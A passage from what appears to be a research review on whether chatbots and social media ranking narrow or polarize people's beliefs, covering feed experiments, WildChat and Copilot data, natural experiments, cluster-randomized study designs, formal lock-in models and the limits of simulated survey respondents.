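For conservatives, the two personalized rankings worked the other way round. Personalized engagement ranking imitates what large platforms do. Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that people on both sides approve of, and X already uses a version of it to select the notes that users attach to misleading posts. Intelligence-based ranking shows people arguments that the other side values and their own side tends to ignore, because agreement on a factual question doesn't help if everyone agrees on the wrong answer.

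Three of the topics were matters of opinion: whether social media platforms should never remove content, whether all public bathrooms should be gender neutral, and whether religion has been good for humanity. For these, Burton and colleagues defined consensus as a fall in the variance of beliefs. They drew 10,000 groups of 100 people from each condition and counted how often a group with one ranking had a better result than a group with another.

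Averaged over the three topics, bridging beat personalized engagement in 65 percent of comparisons. But it beat random posts in only 35 percent, ordinary engagement in 38 percent, and intelligence-based ranking in 33 percent. So three arguments chosen at random seem to have brought people together more than three chosen to bridge the divide. The bridging rule may partly explain this, because it uses a ratio, which ignores how popular a post is. A post with five upvotes from each side would rank above one with 100 from one side and 90 from the other.

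The other three topics were forecasts: whether a US stock index would fall, whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record, and whether President Biden's approval rating would exceed 44 percent. Intelligence-based ranking improved the accuracy of the average forecast more than random posts did in 67 percent of comparisons, more than personalized engagement in 60 percent, and more than bridging in 57 percent, but more than ordinary engagement in only 17 percent. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* quotes Burton as saying that the intelligence algorithm beat engagement-based ranking, but in the 2024 figures it beat only personalized engagement. The ordinary engagement feed did well on accuracy even though it contained the posts that participants rated as least civil and most emotional.

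These percentages are much weaker evidence than they look. Each condition had only about 199 people, so the groups of 100 overlap heavily, and drawing 10,000 of them doesn't add participants. Results from these groups vary about as much as the whole pool's result would if someone repeated the experiment with new people. For a single topic, the percentage of wins therefore behaves like a one-sided confidence level. A figure of 65 percent corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 standard errors, and conventional significance would require about 97.5 percent. Even if the effect were equal and independent across the three topics, averaging them would give a difference of only about 0.7 standard errors.

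The test for "partial support" was also easy to pass. It required bridging to win more than 51 percent of comparisons against at least one other ranking. If none of the five rankings had any effect, bridging would have a one in five chance of coming last, so it would pass about 80 percent of the time. The plan was public in advance, which rules out choosing the threshold after seeing the data.

Burton and colleagues describe the results as highly topic-specific, and *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that neither alternative was better in every situation. With only three opinion topics, replacing one could change the rankings. Two of the three forecast events did not happen, so a feed that simply made people more sceptical would have seemed to make them better informed.

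Personalized engagement did worst on consensus, and this is the finding most worth repeating with more people and topics. A plausible mechanism is that each side sees mainly arguments its own members like. Participants also rated the posts it selected as the most insightful and gave them the most upvotes, much as people in the chatbot experiments saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased. If the result holds up, user satisfaction would be a poor guide to how a system affects the spread of beliefs. However, the total variance can't show whether the two parties moved apart or people within each party did.

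### From feeds to chatbots

A feed selects from posts that other people have written, whereas a chatbot composes its answer. Bridging-based ranking works only if somebody has written a post that both sides like, but a chatbot can write one on request. A chatbot can also put several viewpoints into a single reply. Research on feeds often counts sources, which would miss most of this variety, so counting arguments would work better. If a chatbot gives everyone the same four arguments, the formula for diets gives 4 = 4 × 1. If it gives liberals two of them and conservatives the other two, the formula gives 4 = 2 × 2. The total is the same, but in the second case neither group hears the arguments given to the other.

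Chatbots can also respond to a user's particular objections, which a video can't do. This might help explain why a single chatbot conversation raised support for in-state tuition by 20 percentage points in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, when five slanted videos had no detectable effect. The comparison isn't fair, though, because that chatbot was meant to persuade and YouTube's recommendations were not. Walter also found that a page of text changed people's views at least as much as a conversation containing the same arguments, so the ability to reply may not be what makes chatbots persuasive. Either way, the lack of a detectable effect in the YouTube experiments is weak evidence that chatbots won't change what users believe.

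The experiment with hostile posts probably applies least to chatbots. Feeds expose people to other users' anger, while a chatbot rarely insults its user's political opponents unless asked. Using a chatbot might make people feel warmer towards the other side just by taking up time they would have spent on social media, or it might not change those feelings.

The asymmetry on X is more directly relevant to how researchers should study chatbots. The easiest long experiment would ask regular users to give up their chatbot for a month. If their opinions stayed the same, the chatbot might never have influenced them, or its early influence might have lasted. Giving a chatbot to people who have never used one would help distinguish these explanations, but such people are becoming harder to find and may differ from everyone else.

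## What can be measured on a live service?

A chatbot company can see what hundreds of millions of people type, but not what they believe. Measuring how a model changes the spread of beliefs requires surveying people and controlling which version of the model each person gets. Researchers outside the companies have rarely been able to do both, so most have relied on published conversations or on natural experiments based on timing.

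### The WildChat conversations

WildChat's creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to share their conversations. They collected the conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026). Qiu and colleagues analysed a WildChat collection of 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users. They removed 97,809 that looked like automated requests, and in most tests kept only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

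Qiu and colleagues suspected that each new model version would narrow the range of users' ideas, because companies train new versions on recent human writing that earlier versions may have influenced. To test this, they checked whether the trend in the diversity of users' messages changed slope on the dates when WildChat switched to a new version. They fitted one curve to the diversity before each switch and another to the diversity afterwards, then compared the slopes at the switch. Gradual changes, such as growth in the number of users, shouldn't produce a sudden change of slope on that date.

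The trend in lineage diversity, their main measure, bent downwards at all three switches they could test. Results on the other measures were less consistent. At the switch to GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, four of the six measures showed no significant drop, and one of those four pointed upwards (p = 0.06). Over the whole period, lineage diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.

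A second analysis followed individual heavy users, between 181 and 272 of them depending on the measure. It tested whether a person's messages became less diverse after each switch, allowing for the date, the person's language and how long they had been using the site. All six measures showed a decline, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure was not (p = 0.07). The six results are not independent, since they come largely from the same people's messages. These users also all received each new version on the same day, so anything else that happened that day could have affected all of them. The analysis therefore has only three switch dates from which to estimate the effect of a new version, however many conversations it includes.

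Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They say they haven't ruled out every other cause and don't yet know why the drops occurred.

Even a well-established drop in the range of concepts in users' messages would be hard to interpret, because people's messages don't always reflect their beliefs. If a new version refuses to write political jokes, users will stop asking for them, and their messages will cover fewer political concepts even if nobody has changed their mind. People also ask about views they don't hold, paste in other people's text, and repeat words from the chatbot's last answer.

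### When the users change

The spread of opinion on a service can also change because different people start using it. If the made-up population with half at 3 and half at 7 doubled in size, and all the new users were at 5, the SD would fall from 2 to 1.41 even though nobody had changed their mind.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found that new users had this kind of effect on how people used Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot. Between April and September 2024, simple factual questions fell from 62 to 49 percent of conversations, and requests to generate text rose from 6 to 12 percent. Most of the 11,905 individual users they followed barely changed their habits, so these figures alone would overstate how much people were learning to use the chatbot for harder tasks. The trends for the whole service were about three times as large as those for individuals, mainly because people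 who joined later behaved differently from the start.

The political mix of users could change in a similar way. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) reports that 27.8 percent of Democrats and 22.5 percent of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025. If that gap closed, the average opinion among users would become more conservative even if no one's views changed.

WildChat's users are also unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson compared a later, larger release of WildChat with Copilot. Among the least active users, programming made up 14.5 percent of WildChat conversations and 5.1 percent of Copilot ones, while creative writing made up 21.6 and 3.5 percent. These differences make it hard to accept Qiu and colleagues' description of the earlier release they used as free of self-selection bias. WildChat also identifies people only by a scrambled form of their internet address,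 so the data can show one person with two devices as two users, or everyone in a shared office as a single user.

Following the same accounts removes the problem of new users, but an average across those accounts can still hide changes in opposite directions, as Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge about their own results. They also found that individual Copilot users came to use it for 10 to 30 percent fewer tasks and subjects over time. Each person's use could narrow in this way whether people were becoming more alike or less alike.

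### Bans, launches and staggered releases

Sometimes a government or company changes who can use a model, and researchers can treat the change as a natural experiment. The best-known case is Italy, where OpenAI disabled ChatGPT on March 31, 2023, after the data protection authority objected to how the company handled personal data, and restored it on April 28. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses the ban to study software developers, comparing those in Italy with those in France or Portugal. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares in Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed those of less exposed firms by about 9 percent during the ban.

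These studies measured work and share prices, not beliefs. Even with good opinion surveys, the ban would have been a weak test. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that developers' output dropped sharply but soon recovered, apparently because Italians found ways around the block. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, was never blocked. The experiment on X's feed also suggested that removing a system doesn't necessarily undo its effects.

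ChatGPT's launch is another possible natural experiment. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. They scored each from −1 (liberal vocabulary) to +1 (conservative vocabulary) and compared the three months before and after the launch with the same months a year earlier. They concluded that ChatGPT had made liberals more liberal and conservatives more conservative.

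Their own estimates suggest a different explanation. Adding up the coefficients gives the change in each year separately:

| Authors | Change a year before the launch | Change at the launch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative-leaning | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

The two groups barely moved when ChatGPT appeared. The apparent polarization comes from the earlier year, when both groups moved towards the centre, probably because of regression to the mean. Wang and colleagues classified commenters by what they wrote from June to November 2021, which includes the whole "before" period of the comparison year. Some people counted as liberal only because they happened to use liberal vocabulary in those months, so their later comments looked more moderate. The classification window also closed just as the comparison year's "after" period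 began, which would make the shift look sudden. The study is therefore poor evidence that ChatGPT drove the two sides apart. Its finding that comments became less toxic doesn't have this flaw, because the researchers didn't classify commenters by toxicity.

A staggered release gives a better comparison. In 2023 the petition site Change.org added an AI tool that drafts petitions from a short description, and fully launched it in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) subtracted the change in Australia from the change in the other three countries to remove any trend that all four share. The average similarity between two petitions rose by 0.056, or 23 percent of its earlier level. Style also changed among people who wrote petitions both before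 and after the tool arrived, so new writers can't be the whole explanation.

The tool also made the median petition 49 percent longer. Liu and Shu showed that longer texts have more similar embeddings regardless of content, so length probably accounts for part of the 0.056. Because the release varied only by country, the main comparison is between three countries with the tool and one without. A check that added New Zealand and India gave consistent results.

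The online question-and-answer network Stack Exchange provides more units to compare, because its communities banned AI-written answers on different dates. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) found that the banning communities and the others had similar rates of apparently AI-written answers before the bans. Afterwards, the banning communities had significantly lower rates, but such answers didn't disappear. When a ban or launch only partly changes who uses AI, the difference in outcomes understates the effect of the AI itself. The communities also chose whether to ban, and those that did may have had problems that the others didn't.

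### Surveying the same people again

Researchers can measure beliefs directly with survey panels. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults, all members of a standing panel, about AI. Researchers could use a panel like this to record people's opinions before they start using a chatbot and again a year later, and compare those people with others who never started.

People choose whether to use chatbots, which makes the effects of use hard to measure. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with a chatbot for four weeks. They found no overall differences in wellbeing between the assigned conditions, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling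 may have used it more. A panel without random assignment would only allow comparisons between people who chose different amounts of use.

*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month field experiment on the political attitudes of 600 to 900 adults. With 900 people split into two equal groups, the experiment could reliably detect a change of about 14 percent in the standard deviation of their ratings, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for their first answers. That would be enough to find a large change in the spread but not a modest one.

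Asking people whether a chatbot has changed their minds can't replace asking what they think. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, about 44 percent of the participants who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers don't show which way their views moved, and the effect on the spread of beliefs depends on the direction.

### When users talk to one another

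Companies usually test a new version of a model with an A/B test, which gives it to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. This works well for outcomes that don't spread between people, such as how quickly someone finishes a task. The comparison is inaccurate for opinions because they can spread from one group to the other.

Suppose a company gives half of each of the two camps at 3 and 7 a new version that moves its users half a point towards the middle. These users repeat its arguments to friends who still have the old version, and those friends move a quarter of a point. The SD is now 1.5 among people with the new version and 1.75 among people with the old one, so the split test shows a fall of 14 percent. If everyone had the new version, the SD would fall from 2 to 1.5, or by 25 percent. The split test underestimates the effect because the new version also changed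 the views of the comparison group.

Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2019) show in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* that when users influence one another, a split test still estimates the average effect of changing one person's treatment while everyone else's stays as the experiment assigned it. In a large sample the estimate will be close to the truth if each person influences only a limited number of others, though the usual confidence intervals may be too narrow. A developer deciding whether to release a version also needs to know the difference between everyone having it and nobody having it. Sävje and colleagues note that under similar conditions no method reliably converges on that difference as the sample grows.

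Interference can also make an effect look larger than it is. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in Kenya that randomly chose villages and then gave about $400 to a random half of the households in each. Three years later, recipients were consuming $235 a month and their neighbours $188, a difference of $47. Households in villages without any payments were consuming $217, so by comparison recipients had gained only $18 and their neighbours had lost $29. A study that only compared households within the same village would have counted the neighbours' loss as part of the recipients' gain. The same could happen with beliefs if people who don't use a chatbot react against the opinions of people who do.

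### Assigning whole communities

The Kenyan experiment could separate these effects because it also randomized villages. Assigning whole groups of people is called cluster randomization. If people talk mostly within their own community, comparing communities captures both the model's effect on its users and those users' effect on others. Conversations between communities dilute the difference, so towns with few outside ties would work better than neighbouring suburbs. Almost everywhere, though, people have online friends in other communities.

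Varying the share of people who get the new version shows more. Under this two-stage design, researchers first randomly assign each community a share, such as none, half or all, and then randomly choose which people within it get the new version. Dean, Papadogeorgou and Forastiere (2025), in *Effective treatment allocation strategies under partial interference*, distinguish the effects that designs like this can separate:

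- the direct effect, from changing one person's treatment while the plan for everyone else stays the same
- the indirect effect, from changing the plan for everyone else while one person's own treatment stays the same
- the overall effect on the community's average, from changing the plan as a whole

A half-finished release can give a misleading picture of the spread of beliefs even if users don't talk to each other. Suppose a new version raises the score of everyone who uses it by one point. If everyone has it, the SD stays at 2. If a random half of each camp has it, the gap between those with and without it adds 0.25 to the variance, and the SD rises to 2.06. The spread would therefore grow during the first half of the release and shrink back during the second, even though the version affects everyone identically.

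Who gets the new version first can also matter. Dean and colleagues point out that treating the same share of a community can have different results if the treated people are more influential or respond more strongly. A company that starts with paying subscribers might reach the people who talk about politics most, or least, so the results wouldn't necessarily apply to the general release.

A model's effect can also differ between communities for more than one reason. Owusu (2024), in *A Nonparametric Test of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects under Interference*, gives the example of a vaccine that works better in one city than another, perhaps because the residents differ or because more of them are vaccinated. Likewise, if a new version of the model affects opinion less in rural areas, rural people may be harder to persuade, or fewer of their neighbours may use it. Owusu's method tests these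 explanations separately, but its theory relies on a large number of communities.

A holdout group is easier to run. The company releases the new version to almost everyone but keeps a small random group, perhaps 1 percent, on the old one for months. On a service with a billion users, that is ten million people, so chance error would be tiny. But people in the holdout hear the new version's arguments from the other 99 percent. A holdout can therefore show whether using the new version directly still affects beliefs months later, but not how the population's beliefs would have developed if nobody had received it.

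### An example study

Suppose a developer is about to release a new version and wants to know whether it will change the spread of opinion on public policy. The study could run as follows:

1. A survey organization recruits 100 randomly chosen adults in each of 150 communities. They rate ten policies from 0 to 10 and report their party and how often they use the chatbot.
2. The developer randomly assigns 50 communities to each of three shares. None, half or all of the accounts there get the new version, and the rest keep the old one.
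3. Six months later, the survey organization puts the same questions to the same people.
4. Analysts calculate the measures they had chosen before the first survey. The main one is the SD of ratings within a community, averaged over the policies. Others are the share of people near each end of the scale and the variance within and between parties.

If the new version worked like the one in the example above, and everyone used the chatbot, the results would be:

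| Share with the new version | SD, new version | SD, old version | SD, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Half | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.63 |
| All | 1.5 | – | 1.5 |

The last column shows how the release affects a whole community. We can tell that people with the old version changed too, because the middle row has 1.75 where the row above has 2.0. An ordinary split test would produce only the middle row.

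The study should include people who don't use the chatbot, since users may influence them. Aronow and colleagues describe a voting experiment that suggests a simple way to detect this influence. Campaigners visited two-voter households and urged whoever answered the door either to vote or to recycle. The researchers then compared turnout among the housemates who hadn't come to the door. A chatbot study could similarly survey people who live with a user.

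### How many communities and how many versions

When communities are the units, chance error depends on how many there are as well as on how many people answer the survey. If ratings follow a bell curve, the standard error of the difference in log SD between two arms is about

√(2 × (v + 1/(2m)) ÷ G)

where G is the number of communities in each arm, m is the number of people surveyed in each community, and v is the natural variance in log SD between communities. Suppose that communities' SDs typically differ by about 5 percent, so that v is 0.0025. For the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect on a single policy, the study would need:

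| Effect of the new version | People surveyed per community | Communities per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Raises everyone's SD by 5% | 100 | 50 |
| Raises everyone's SD by 5% | 1,000 | 20 |
| Raises the SD by 5% among users, a third of adults | 100 | 420 |
| Raises the SD by 5% among users, a third of adults | 1,000 | 170 |

Surveying ten times as many people in each community reduces the number of communities needed by only about 60 percent. Low use raises that number far more. If two-thirds of adults never open the chatbot and nobody influences them, a 5 percent change among users is a 1.7 percent change across the whole community. Two arms of 420 communities each would mean surveying 84,000 people twice, more than took part in the British experiment on 19 models.

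If communities' SDs in the first and second surveys have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the first survey reduces the number of communities needed by 36 percent, from 420 to about 270. Alternatively, surveying only people who used the chatbot before the assignment brings the number back to about 50 per arm, but studying everyone else then requires a separate sample.

The difference between two versions may be smaller than 5 percent. The models from six companies that Hewitt and colleagues tested had similar effects on average opinions, and two versions from one company are probably more alike. Using a chatbot at all could have a larger effect than switching versions, but the example study doesn't measure that effect because every community already has the old version. A developer could measure it by launching a new service in some places later than others, as Change.org did with its writing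 tool.

The study tests only one release, however many communities take part. It could show that this version narrowed opinion, but not that new versions generally do. Each release counts as one observation for that question, so even ten releases would be a small sample. Repeating the study at every release would also begin to show how much the influence common to all users varies between versions.

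### Privacy and access

Assigning versions by community helps protect privacy, because researchers don't need to see anyone's conversations. The developer only has to disclose which communities received which version, and the survey organization can collect opinions without giving them to the developer. Protecting privacy is harder in communities where half the accounts get the new version, because analysts must know which version each person had. If the developer displayed the version in users' settings, participants could report it themselves.

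Analysing conversations is much more intrusive. Microsoft's study of Copilot removed personal details automatically, kept the data on secure systems and reported only figures that combined more than 200 users. The same threshold would prevent the example study from publishing results for communities of 100 people, and would make rare but large changes harder to report because few people experience them. Mapping who talks to whom would be even more sensitive. Owusu cites a Canadian government plan to use network data to match unemployed people with services, which was abandoned over concerns about data security.

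Only the developer can decide which version each account receives, so Qiu and colleagues argue that AI companies are best placed to run randomized studies on their own services. They also suggest that outsiders could recruit volunteers to install a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, as other researchers have done with social media feeds. Researchers could use an extension to randomize individuals, but it would reach only volunteers who use the chatbot in a browser, and they would rarely make up most of a community.

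The Copilot study measured behaviour, and the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, whose team included OpenAI staff, measured wellbeing. Neither measured the spread of political beliefs, and no other study described here reports that a developer or government has measured it on a live service.

Developers could make outside research much easier by publishing their release records. Corpus and colleagues could study Change.org's tool partly because the company confirmed when the tool launched in each country. The company had also run a 26-week split test before the full launch, but the researchers had to exclude all 82,504 petitions from that period because they didn't know which users had the tool. A record of who had access, with names removed, could have let them analyze those petitions as a randomized experiment.

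## Can short studies or simulated users predict the long run?

Short studies can't show how years of chatbot use will change the spread of beliefs unless we also know how the effects of repeated conversations add up. Mathematical models rely on assumptions about this, and their forecasts mostly follow from those assumptions. Simulated users don't provide this knowledge either, because language models imitating people reproduce averages much better than disagreement.

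### Fifty conversations

Suppose a chatbot takes the same position with everyone, and each use moves a user's opinion 2 percent of the remaining distance toward that position. If none of this effect fades, 50 uses each would leave 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent, of the original spread. In the made-up population with half at 3 and half at 7, the SD would fall from 2 to 0.73.

If people instead drift back towards their original opinions between uses, the spread settles where each use pulls people in as much as the drift lets them out:

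share of the spread that remains = f ÷ (1 − (1 − f)(1 − c))

where c is the share of the distance that one use closes, and f is the share of the accumulated effect that fades before the next use. If half the effect fades in a month, f depends on how often people use the chatbot.

| Use | Fades between uses | Spread after 50 uses | Spread in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with no fading | 0% | 36% | 0% |
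| Daily | 2.3% | 59% | 54% |
| Weekly | 15% | 90% | 90% |
| Monthly | 50% | 98% | 98% |

An experiment that measured opinions right after one conversation would find the same 2 percent fall in all four cases. It would need about 19,000 people per group to detect that fall, and the result still would not show which row applies.

There is little evidence on how quickly the effects fade. In Walter's experiment, the shift in opinions on Ukraine towards the midpoint was still detectable after a month, while the effects of partisan chatbots on feelings about the parties had almost disappeared by then. Neither experiment repeated the conversation.

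Later conversations may also have less effect than the first. If the second use closes half as much of the distance as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, 50 uses leave 91 percent of the spread even if the effects don't fade. Such a decline is plausible if chatbots mainly move people by raising arguments they hadn't considered, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest. But people might also come to trust a chatbot more with use, which would make later conversations more influential.

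A longer trial could help show whether the effect fades. After 28 daily conversations, the spread of beliefs would be 57 percent of its original size with no fading and 68 percent if half the effect fades in a month. About 260 people per group would be enough to distinguish these two cases. The main difficulty would be getting people to discuss the same policy 28 times.

### Shared and personalized models

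*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) analyses a similar process in writing style. Each writer has a preferred style, and repeated use of a language model draws their writing towards a mixture of that style and the model's. If the model's share of the mixture is λ for every writer, the differences between writers shrink to 1 − λ times the differences between their preferred styles. The table above shows a special case, in which daily use corresponds to a λ of about 0.46.

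They compare three arrangements. In the first, everyone uses one model that never changes. In the second, developers keep retraining the shared model on what its users write. Retraining changes the style everyone moves towards, but the writers end up just as far apart as in the first, at 1 − λ.

In the third, each writer has a personal model that learns partly from that writer and partly from everybody. If a share ρ of each model's new training data comes from its own writer, writers keep (1 − λ) ÷ (1 − ρλ) of their original differences. When λ is 0.5 and ρ is two-thirds, they keep 75 percent, compared with 50 percent under a shared model. In simulations with 100 writers, raising ρ from 0 to 1 tripled the final diversity.

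In this model, personalization can at best preserve the original spread, because a personalized AI only mixes its user's style with the population's. The equations omit the possibility that a chatbot exaggerates its user's opinions, which could widen the spread. They also describe style rather than belief, and the simulations use illustrative values that were not estimated from data.

The value of λ might change. In a model by Thejaswi and colleagues, writers choose how far to conform, weighing the rewards of a standard, readable style against the value of their own. They conform more than is best for the group, because each ignores how much others benefit from the contrast between styles. With one plausible set of payoffs, writers keep a third of their differences, when keeping half would be best for everyone. A forecast based on λ measured under today's incentives could therefore be wrong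 if employers or teachers started rewarding a different style.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Qiu and colleagues, who analysed the WildChat data, also built a formal model of how a population could become stuck on a false belief. One language model and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number, and each takes a new, noisy measurement in every round. Users report their beliefs to the language model, which combines them and sends back an answer. Users then combine that answer with their own measurements.

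Users mistakenly treat the model's answer as independent evidence, although it already reflects their earlier reports. The model then treats their next reports the same way, although those reflect its previous answer.

Two weights determine how much this matters. λ1 is the weight the model gives each user's report, and λ2 is the weight each user gives the model's answer. A weight of 1 means accepting the other side's stated confidence in full, and 0.5 means counting it as half as strong. If every user becomes one unit more confident, the model's confidence rises by (N − 1) × λ1 units, and each user then gets back

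(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 units.

If this product is above 1, each round trip returns more confidence than went in, so confidence grows exponentially. New measurements add only a fixed amount of confidence per round, so they soon stop making any difference. Beliefs then stay near an early estimate, which is almost certainly not exactly right. If the product is 1 or less, everyone's belief converges on the truth.

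Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak because, with N = 101, both trust weights need only exceed 0.1. With a billion users, the threshold would be about 0.00003, so almost any popular chatbot would lock in false beliefs. This assumes that trust does not fall as N grows, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it tends to, because a poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a talk with five friends.

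The assumption about the weight the model gives each user is even less safe. If training averages people's feedback instead of adding it up, each user's weight is about 1/(N − 1). The product is then λ2, and population size no longer matters. Lock-in would require users to treat the model's answers as stronger evidence than its stated confidence warrants. That could happen, but the condition is much harder to meet.

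The theorem also sets no minimum for the error. If a million users and the model all trusted each other equally, and their measurement errors were independent, the frozen belief would typically be off by roughly a thousandth of one person's measurement error. It could be much further off if everyone's measurements shared a bias. It could also be much further off if users trusted the model heavily while the model gave each of them almost no weight, because the model's early mistakes would then count for more.

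Falling diversity, which Qiu and colleagues treat as an early sign of lock-in, also doesn't distinguish lock-in from learning. In this model, users' beliefs converge whether they are heading for the truth or for a false value.

They then simulated the process in words, with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano playing users and another copy playing an expert that read the users' opinions. Opinions converged near one end of the scale on all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations.

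The instructions probably contributed a lot to this result. They told the simulated users that the expert was knowledgeable, forbade them to say that an issue was complex, and required an unambiguous stance in under ten words. The expert had to choose one of the existing opinions, so it could not propose a compromise that nobody already held.

### Retraining speed and accuracy

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a population in which people repeatedly average the opinions of those they listen to. An AI model learns from everyone's opinions and feeds its summary back to them. The population always reaches a consensus, with or without the model, so the long-run spread of beliefs is zero. But the model can change how close that consensus comes to the average of everyone's original information.

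Suppose a majority is twice as large as a minority, so it should have two-thirds of the influence on the consensus. If people are ten times as likely to listen to a member of their own group, the majority's share rises to 78 percent even without AI. A model could correct this by giving the minority more weight, but the right amount depends on how separate the groups are and how much each relies on the model.

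Acemoglu and colleagues prove that some fixed sets of training weights improve accuracy across the whole range of conditions they consider if the model updates slowly enough, but essentially none do if it updates quickly enough. Fast updating feeds the current distortions back to the people who produced them. A developer who knew the exact conditions might still find weights that help, so the result doesn't mean that fast updating always does harm. The proof covers only very segregated populations, although Acemoglu and colleagues say that this condition is sufficient, not necessary.

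They also find that local models, each trained on the community with first-hand knowledge of a topic, improve accuracy on every topic. Replacing them with one global model lowers accuracy on at least one topic. This advantage depends on knowing which community is well informed, and in politics people often disagree about that.

| Model | What keeps people apart | Long-run spread | What feedback or retraining changes |
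|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Nothing lasting | Zero | Whether everyone converges on the truth |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Nothing lasting | Zero, even without AI | How accurate the consensus is |
| Thejaswi and colleagues, shared model | Each writer's preferred style | 1 − λ | Which style people move towards |
| Thejaswi and colleagues, personalized models | Preferred style and a personal model | (1 − λ) ÷ (1 − ρλ) | How much of the difference survives |

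The first two models can't forecast the spread of political beliefs because they rule out lasting disagreement, and Americans have argued about abortion for decades without approaching consensus. The third model allows lasting disagreement, but researchers would have to measure λ for beliefs before they could use it to predict how much disagreement would last.

### Do simulated respondents disagree enough?

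Some researchers give a language model a description of a person, such as a 45-year-old man who is a strong Republican, and ask it to answer survey questions as that person would. If the simulated answers varied as much as real people's answers do, researchers could cheaply simulate years of chatbot use.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, based 14,000 simulated respondents on real participants in the European Social Survey and compared their answers to 15 questions. The description accounted for about 19 percent of the variance in the real people's answers. With the total human variance set to 1, their figures imply roughly the following:

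| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the description | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Variance among people with the same description | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Overall SD | 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The overall standard deviation of Gemini's simulated answers is close to that of real people's answers only because two errors nearly cancel. The simulated answers vary too much between descriptions and too little within each description. Asking the same question again adds little of the missing variation, since the variation between repeated answers was only 12 percent of the variation that the description leaves unexplained among real people.

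Newer models don't necessarily simulate people better. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared three models' answers with American survey responses. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in the models' answers as in real people's. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three, was the furthest from human answers on every measure, and the standard deviation of its answers within each party was only 41 percent of the human figure. It answered all of a simulated person's questions at once, which may have made its answers more uniform.

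A model that favours the most common answer underrepresents minority opinions. If 60 percent of a group hold one view and 40 percent hold another, a model that always gives the first view matches a randomly chosen member 60 percent of the time, while one that gives the two views in their true proportions matches only 52 percent of the time. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, propose that training for accuracy encourages models to favour the most common answer.

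One study divided participants in a 2020 American survey into 395 groups by sex, race, education and religion. In 40 percent of the groups, more than 95 percent of members gave the same answer on abortion. GPT-4's answers were that uniform for 80 percent of the groups. The real gap is probably larger, because the survey averaged only about 16 people per group, and a group with one or two members can easily look unanimous when the population it represents is not. GPT-4 is an old model, but newer models' answers also vary too little, which suggests that the problem remains.

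Describing simulated users in more detail does not reliably make their answers more accurate. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on American data from the World Values Survey. Adding personal details produced no clear overall improvement, and the distortions disproportionately affected a few questions and underrepresented groups.

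### Beliefs that fit together too neatly

Simulated people combine opinions that don't follow a party line much less often than real people do. In the comparison by Bang and colleagues, simulated people's answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey and found the same general problem. The models exaggerated the main dimension of disagreement and missed secondary ones.

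A chatbot might change how opinions on different issues go together. A simulation that starts with most issues already aligned leaves little room to forecast further alignment.

Making the simulated people's answers more random weakens the correlations but makes the answers change too often. In one of the surveys, real people's answers crossed the scale's midpoint over ten days in 8.1 percent of cases. With the usual methods for adding variety, simulated people's answers did so in 15 to 18 percent of cases, although nothing had happened to them. In a before-and-after study, this noise would look like changes of opinion.

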